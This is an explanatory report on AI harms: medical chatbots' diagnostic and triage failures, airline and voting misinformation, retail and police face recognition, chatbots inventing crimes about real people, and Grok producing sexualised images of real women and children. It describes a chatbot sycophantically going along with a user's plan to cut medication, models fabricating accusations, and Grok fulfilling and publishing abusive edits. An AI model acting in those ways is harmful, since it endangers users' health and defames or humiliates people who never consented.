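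In a 2025 paper, Microsoft described an earlier version of the system, which makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the top-ranked diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the panel's work. A separate program, called the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked.

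The hardest cases somewhat overstate the system's advantage, because a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The more typical emergency cases are a better guide, and MAI-DxO had a wide lead on those too.

The gatekeeper, however, never forgets a symptom or leaves out an embarrassing one, as a real patient might. MAI-DxO also keeps asking questions because Microsoft built it to investigate, whereas a consumer chatbot usually answers whatever the user has typed. The study measured how well an AI system can reach a diagnosis when it controls the investigation, so it doesn't show whether a worried person at home would end up with the right one.

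### What happened when members of the public used chatbots

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested that in a randomised experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Each scenario described a person's symptoms, circumstances and medical history. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

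The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a health website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with just under half for the control group, so the chatbots appear to have made people worse at working out what might be wrong.

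The models alone, given all the facts, chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, so a model that can name the illness may still misjudge how soon the person needs help. The models' users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

The experiment has two main limits. Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or less carefully if they were panicking. The three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge, and their questions to users may be better. But the 2024 models already scored 94.9% at naming conditions, so more medical knowledge alone could not have closed most of the gap.

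### Where the information gets lost

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. The chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them. Out of 100 cases, the models could identify a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full description. When talking to a person, they mentioned one in about 70, and the person's final answer included one in fewer than 35, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

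Some of the first loss occurred because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The participants are hardly to blame, because doctors need training to know which details matter. Someone with a bad headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

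Chatbots often answer medical questions without first asking what a doctor would ask, and the assumptions they make can be dangerous. In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which is toxic, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. ChatGPT gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer was correct for that use but not for a diet.

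Small differences in wording also changed the advice participants received in the Oxford experiment. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One chatbot reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other suggested lying down in a dark room.

The second loss came when people had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, but only about a third of those were correct, and participants had no good way to tell which. If someone with a brain haemorrhage is given a list of migraine, tension headache and brain haemorrhage, the list includes the right answer but does them little good if they decide they have a migraine.

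Companies often test chatbots with other language models playing the patient, which is quicker and cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues also tried this, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far above the human rate. A company that relied on simulated patients would therefore greatly overestimate how well its chatbot helps people.

Wan's conversations went wrong in a different way. She reported her symptoms repeatedly, so the model did not lack information. But she had asked for help reducing her medicine, and the model allegedly treated that goal as settled and explained each new symptom to fit it. A doctor would have questioned the goal. Better questions from the chatbot could help with the failures that Bean's team found, but a sycophantic model could still go along with a dangerous plan, however good its questions were.

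### Recognising an emergency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it soon afterwards. They wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 replies with doctors' judgements of how urgent each case was.

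ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. But it told some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two when they needed to go to hospital at once. In borderline cases, the recommendation was much more likely to change when a relative offered reassurance, usually towards less urgent care. OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model.

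OpenAI's objection has some support. The Mount Sinai team had asked for a choice between four levels of urgency. David Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated part of the test with 17 cases and five general models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they wrote the cases as ordinary messages from patients, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points overall, and from 48% to 80% on a case of severe asthma. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words but picked a less urgent option when they had to choose from the list.

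The 52% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary conversations. But Navarro's team didn't test ChatGPT Health, and their messages came from researchers who knew which symptoms to mention. Bean's results suggest that real users would leave some out. A convincing test would let ordinary people talk freely with the current product and would record what they decided to do.

A chatbot that told nearly everyone to go to hospital would miss few emergencies, but it would also send many people who didn't need to go. OpenAI said in January that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency, that would be 230,000 people. If ChatGPT wrongly told 5% of the others to go to hospital, about 11.5 million people a week would either go unnecessarily or learn to ignore the advice.

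### Why people follow bad advice

Over-reliance means trusting advice more than its accuracy justifies. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues studied it by showing 300 people medical answers written by doctors or generated by AI. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They trusted even inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

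Good answers can produce over-reliance too. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a person who asks 20 unrelated questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). But because 19 of every 20 answers are right on average, the person learns that checking is usually a waste of time. The wrong answer sounds as confident as the others, and someone like Wan, who had consulted ChatGPT for years, has already received a lot of apparently useful advice from it.

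Warnings have become rarer as the models have improved. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that language models included a medical disclaimer in 26% of their answers to health questions in 2022 but in fewer than 1% in 2025. People would soon skip a disclaimer that appeared on every answer. A warning would be more useful when the stakes are high and the user is about to do something hard to reverse, such as stopping a medicine.

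Relying on a chatbot can still be reasonable for someone who can't afford a doctor or faces a three-week wait, since the alternative may be a search engine or nothing. The best available evidence comparing chatbots with web search is Bean's study, in which the control group mostly searched the web and did at least as well as the chatbot users. The study needs repeating with current models.

### A refund from Air Canada

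In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the discounts some airlines give to grieving relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

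British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

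The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy. Rivers asked why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave wrong information and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

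Almost every fact contested in Wan's case was settled in Moffatt's. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's exact words, the airline's own policy showed that they were wrong, and the loss could be calculated by comparing two fares. Air Canada ran the chatbot to serve its customers, so it could hardly call asking about a fare misuse. Nobody had to work out how an illness would have developed without the advice, or whether a person in distress would have acted differently.

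The ruling has less force than its fame suggests, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. A company that publishes wrong information about its own fares is also in a different position from one whose general chatbot answers questions about anything. Rivers had no details of how the airline's chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been a simpler program with prewritten answers. Its design didn't affect the result, because the case depended on what the customer read.

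### Wrong answers about voting

Voting information is almost as easy to check as an airline's policy, since election offices publish the deadlines and rules. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, seven chatbots were tested on voting logistics for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026).

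The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude is among the strongest models, so general ability is evidently a poor guide here. Voting rules change often and vary by state and county, so a chatbot that relies on its training data or finds last year's web page can give an outdated answer.

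Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which outside companies use to build their own products. That is a fair objection to a test of what ordinary users see, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website, so any inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

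A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer has no refund to claim, and may never find out that the chatbot was the reason. Election officials can't correct the mistake, because the answer appeared in a private conversation. A chatbot could avoid most of these errors by sending people to their local election office for dates and places, though this would take them one extra click.

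## False accusations: face recognition in shops and invented crimes

Face recognition in shops can harm people who never chose to use an AI system, unlike the patients, airline passengers and voters who asked a chatbot and got wrong answers. An employee may tell a shopper to leave because the system has mistaken her for a thief, and she may never learn why. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, described in detail how this can happen when it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023.

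### How Rite Aid's system worked

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020, according to the FTC's summary of the case. The company didn't tell customers, and it instructed employees not to tell them or the media.

When Rite Aid employees suspected someone of theft or another crime, they enrolled that person in a watchlist by adding a picture, with a name and year of birth if known. The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes a photograph of a driver's licence or a video screen. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

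Cameras then captured the faces of people entering or moving through the store. Face recognition software typically converts a face into a set of numbers describing its features and scores how closely those numbers match each face on the watchlist. When a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees saw the camera image, the watchlist picture and an instruction, but usually not the score, so a doubtful match looked the same as a near-certain one. The most common instruction, "Approach and Identify", meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

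### What went wrong in the stores

Rite Aid's rules called for pictures with even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but employees regularly enrolled pictures that were blurred or dark, or that showed people looking away from the camera. One picture was uploaded with an instruction to contact the police, and an executive told a vendor later that day that it had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

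The FTC says Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether the software had been tested for accuracy, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company didn't measure false alerts during its pilot, and it switched to a second vendor without asking for test results. A quick look at the alerts would have revealed a problem. In five days, the software matched one watchlist picture more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country. Another picture, which employees in the Bronx enrolled in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

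Employees were poorly prepared to catch these errors. Company policy gave them an hour or two of training, mostly on how to operate the software. They were supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, but most entries on the watchlist had no name. They recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid couldn't calculate how often the system was wrong. Many also went further than instructed. For alerts that called only for observing a customer or offering service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

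The errors fell unevenly. Rite Aid had 80% of its stores in areas where white people were the largest group, but only 40% of its stores with face recognition were in such areas. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. In one case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

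Because of false matches, employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their children or colleagues, and stopped them from buying medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distressed that her mother missed work. Employees recorded thousands of false alerts in eight months, but so many outcomes are missing that nobody knows how many customers they confronted.

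Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The company said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. But many of the FTC's figures come from records kept by Rite Aid and its vendors, which makes them stronger evidence than one customer's recollection.

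### How a small error rate produces many alerts

Suppose the software compares each visitor with every face on the watchlist, and each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely matching an innocent visitor. With 5,000 faces on the list, an innocent visitor's chance of avoiding a false match is 0.99999^5,000, or about 95.1%. The other 4.9% of innocent visitors trigger an alert.

Suppose that two of the 1,000 visitors are on the list and the software recognises both. Employees then receive about 51 alerts, 49 of which concern innocent people. An employee who acts on every alert will confront the wrong person 96% of the time.

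The table shows how many of 1,000 innocent visitors would trigger an alert with lists of different lengths and two false-match rates.

| Faces on the watchlist | 1 in 100,000 per comparison | 1 in 1,000,000 per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 49 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 393 | 49 |

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts even if the software is no worse, so Rite Aid's push to enrol more people raised every innocent customer's risk of being wrongly flagged. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found the same pattern when it tested the system that London's police use. At one setting, it estimated that a list of 1,000 people would produce one false alert for every 60,000 passers-by, and a list of 10,000 would produce one for every 6,000.

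Raising the threshold corresponds to moving from the table's middle column to its right-hand column. This usually causes more missed matches, particularly for people with poor-quality pictures.

A blurred face has fewer distinguishing details, so it can resemble many people. If one bad picture falsely matches 1 in 100 visitors, it causes as many false alerts as 1,000 good pictures. Adding it to the list of 5,000 would raise false alerts from 49 to about 58 per 1,000 visitors, so deleting a few bad pictures can prevent many false alerts.

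These calculations assume that each comparison is independent of the others. But someone who looks like a person on the list may trigger an alert on every visit. Even if the average error rate is low, the same customer may be stopped each time she collects a prescription.

### What the order requires

A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on February 23, 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the pictures it had collected, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them.

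The order also covers any other biometric security system, such as one that recognises voices, and face recognition once the ban ends. Rite Aid must test such a system before using it and every year afterwards, with people who consent and in conditions like those in its stores. The tests must show whether errors vary with race, sex, age or disability. At least once a month, the company must remove any picture linked to two or more wrong results. Employees must learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

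The FTC order requires Rite Aid to give customers written notice when it enrols them in its system or takes harmful action because of a match, unless safety prevents it. This may be the most useful requirement, because people can't challenge a match they don't know about. But customers Rite Aid had already accused received no money from the settlement, and the company closed its last stores in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy. The order doesn't bind other retailers, though it shows what the FTC considers reasonable care.

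### Wrongful arrests

Police often use face recognition to identify a suspect. A detective uploads a picture from a crime scene, and the software searches a large database for similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, the best match may be an innocent person who looks very much like him. A witness who sees that person's photograph in a line-up may then pick it out because of the same resemblance. Police can mistake this for independent confirmation of the match.

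The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after face recognition matches, often without basic checks such as looking for an alibi. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure. The *New York Times* reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location placed him miles away. He spent two days in jail.

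Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud when they wrongly identified Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, with the help of face recognition. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail. She was released on Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the case because her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. The software supplied the wrong name, but people made the arrest and did not check the bank records for months.

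Some police software also makes more errors with some groups than others. In December 2025 the British government published tests of a program that police use to search custody photographs. At a low match threshold, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then reversed the change because the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The reversal gave police more leads but also more false ones, which would mostly affect Black and Asian people.

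### The case for face recognition

Shops use face recognition to protect their staff from violence as well as to prevent theft. The best public evidence of its effect comes from New Zealand, where the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island ran a trial in 25 stores in 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported in June 2025 that the trial had reduced serious harmful behaviour by an estimated 16% and had complied with privacy law. Two trained employees had to check each alert, and the company raised the threshold for a match after some misidentifications.

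Cameras in that trial scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which employees confirmed 1,208. The other 534 amount to 2.4 per million scans but 31% of all alerts. A company could truthfully advertise the first rate, but the second is more useful to an employee deciding whether to approach someone.

Accuracy has improved much since Rite Aid's pilot. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs fail to find the right person about once in 1,000 searches of 12 million police photographs. Those photographs are mostly posed and well lit, unlike images from a shop's ceiling camera. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the street in the year to September 2025, and reported 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few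 to establish a rate, but they fit the pattern in the custody tests.

The London figures show that a long watchlist doesn't have to produce thousands of false alerts if the software is good and the threshold is high. But better software can't prevent every false accusation. In January 2026 employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's said the software had worked correctly and staff had approached the wrong man.

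### The crime that ChatGPT invented

A false accusation from face recognition usually involves a real crime, but a chatbot can invent the crime too. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority. noyb pointed out that the story correctly named his home town and said he had three sons, with roughly the right age gap between them. Those details could make the rest more convincing to a neighbour. Holmen told the BBC that his greatest fear was that somebody could read the story and believe it (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

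OpenAI had answered his own complaint with a standard reply, according to noyb. The company told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. Newer versions can search the web, and noyb accepts that this makes a repeat less likely.

### Why models accuse people, and why correction is hard

A model that has seen little or nothing about a person still has to continue the text. The question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" implies that he is known for something. Once the model has written that a private person "gained attention due to a tragic event", a killing is a likely continuation, because news reports often use such phrases about killings. The model then adds details found in real reports, such as a date, a prison sentence and a shocked community.

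Training can reward this kind of guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore scores a quarter of a mark more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will therefore get models that guess.

Searching the web prevents some inventions, but the system can still attach a true fact to the wrong person. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. It may explain the case of James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeatedly described him as serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation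 Suit Against Google* (2026), one version placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, is serving a life sentence there.

What a language model has learned is spread across billions of numbers that also affect its other answers, so its developer cannot remove the false story about Holmen by editing one entry, as a newspaper could edit an article in its archive. The developer can train the model not to repeat the story, but a differently worded question or one in another language may still produce it. A filter can block the person's name, as ChatGPT's did with several names in 2024, but this also blocks true information and affects everyone who shares the name.

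Developers could avoid many of these errors by having the chatbot decline to describe a private person unless it has found a source that is clearly about that person. This would make the chatbot less useful for looking up a plumber or an old classmate, but that seems a small loss compared with falsely accusing someone of murder.

### What data-protection law asks

noyb's complaint for Holmen relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the story, or that anyone except Holmen saw it. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide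 annual turnover.

OpenAI warns users that answers about people may be wrong. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company can't meet the accuracy rule, and says in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse spreading false information. It is hard to decide what counts as a reasonable step for a system that generates statements instead of looking them up. No chatbot could discuss living people if the law demanded perfect accuracy, but accepting a disclaimer as enough would leave Holmen with almost no protection under the rule.

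### Walters v. OpenAI

American defamation law requires more. A claimant generally has to show that a false and damaging statement of fact reached someone else and that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually needs to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Holmen would struggle to show that the statement reached someone else, because it was given in answer to his own question.

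When the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company on May 19, 2025, without a trial.

The court gave three reasons. First, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had read its warnings and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, the court found no evidence of negligence, let alone actual malice, which Walters had to prove as a public figure. He had argued that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was itself negligent, but the court replied that this would make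 OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He notes that if warnings always defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. The first and third reasons would be weaker if an employer believed a similar answer and withdrew a job offer. A private claimant would also not have to prove actual malice.

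### Rulings and settlements since then

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google, alleging that its chatbots had called him a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

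Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says the chatbot told him so. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this as a way of proving actual malice. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory looks weak because a chatbot that can invent a crime can also invent an account of its own programming. Google's internal records would be much better evidence.

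Keene's argument about notice is more promising. He says that after he told Google its statements about him were false, AI Overviews kept publishing similar ones until at least late September 2026. A company may not know in advance what its model will write about a particular man, but that excuse is weaker once he has reported the error. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

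A Munich court has gone further, in a case where AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It held that the summaries were Google's own words, so Google could not rely on the protection it has when it merely lists other people's pages (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*). By October, Forrester counted two German courts that had treated AI Overviews as Google's own words.

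If the Munich ruling stands, companies may stop their systems from summarising accusations against named people. That would protect someone in Keene's position but make it harder to learn that a builder has been convicted of fraud. A narrower response would be to show an accusation only when a linked source makes the same accusation against the same person, and to remove it promptly when that person reports a mistake.

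## Grok and sexual images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Grok posted huge numbers of these images publicly. A sexual picture of a real woman can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, also owned X.

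### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. A user could mention the account in a reply to someone else's photograph and describe a change, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath. In late December X also added a button that let users edit pictures on the site without the poster's permission.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

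Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, but many appeared to be ordinary users. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the Grok images it examined. In several cases a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless edit of her own photograph, and other users then asked in the replies for sexualised versions, which Grok also produced. On January 5 one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, demanding that it be deleted because she had never given permission.

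### What the company changed, and in what order

Journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). On January 3, X issued a statement holding users responsible. It said that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including a permanent ban, as *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reported. (CSAM means child sexual abuse material.) X announced no changes to Grok itself.

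On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but lawmakers and victims called the step "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). A subscription makes a user easier to trace, but X still offered the tool to anyone willing to pay.

On January 14, X went further and said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. It also blocked people from using Grok on X to generate such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate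 app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

*Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. The January changes had therefore dealt with Grok's most public outlet but not others.

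### How many images there were

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images and used Google's Gemini to record whether each showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and sorted them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber.

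| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

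CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH applied the share of sexualised images in the sample to all 4.6 million images. With a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 30,000 images.

Classifier mistakes could affect the estimate more than sampling error. CCDH gave the classifier's F1 score as 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the classifier flagged. If those shares were 91% and 99%, the F1 score would be about 95%, but the true total would be about 2.76 million. That error would be eight times the sampling margin of error.

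CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children, which its researchers checked by hand. From these it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Musk wrote on January 14 that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. This is consistent with CCDH's finding, because its definition of a sexualised image included images of people in underwear or swimwear.

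The definition also doesn't depend on consent, so the three million includes images of people who asked for a picture of themselves in a swimsuit, as Musk apparently did. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million as non-consensual, although CCDH didn't measure consent. None of these estimates gives the number of victims, since users could alter one woman's photograph dozens of times.

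Still, a separate count suggests that the scale of the *New York Times* total is about right. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The *Times* total works out to about 8,300 an hour.

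### Why Grok did so much more harm than undressing apps

Specialist "undressing" apps existed long before Grok's editing button. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 42 times that number of sexualised images of women in nine days. The gap is very large, even though a video takes more work than a picture and many of Grok's images were less explicit.

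Someone using a specialist undressing app has to find it, save a photograph of the victim, upload it and then post the result where others will see it. If, hypothetically, each of these four steps put off two-thirds of the people who reached it, only one in 81 would finish. On X the photograph was already on the screen, and a user only had to type a reply. Many people who would never have looked for an undressing app could act on a passing impulse.

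X also gave the altered pictures an audience. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. An altered picture could therefore appear directly below the original, where friends, colleagues and followers of the woman pictured were likely to see it. Each picture also showed other users what Grok would produce on request.

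xAI had few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Who is responsible

A user asks Grok for the image, Grok makes it, and the platform publishes it. The person harmed is the woman in the picture, who may never have used Grok. The case falls between misuse and malfunction, the usual categories in safety frameworks, because users intended the harm but a working safeguard would have blocked their requests.

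X was right in its first statement that users bear responsibility. Many of them could see that the woman pictured had not agreed, and some ignored her objections. But X suspends accounts one by one, after the pictures are out, while a model that refuses the requests stops everyone at once. X showed on January 14 that it could restrict the model, and it could have done so before it added the editing button, with little downside for anyone except people who wanted revealing pictures of themselves.

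American law generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post, but that protection is weaker if the platform's own chatbot made the image, for much the same reason that the Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as Google's words. xAI could answer that Grok only carried out a user's instructions, as photo-editing software does, but Grok, unlike that software, publishes the result under its maker's account.

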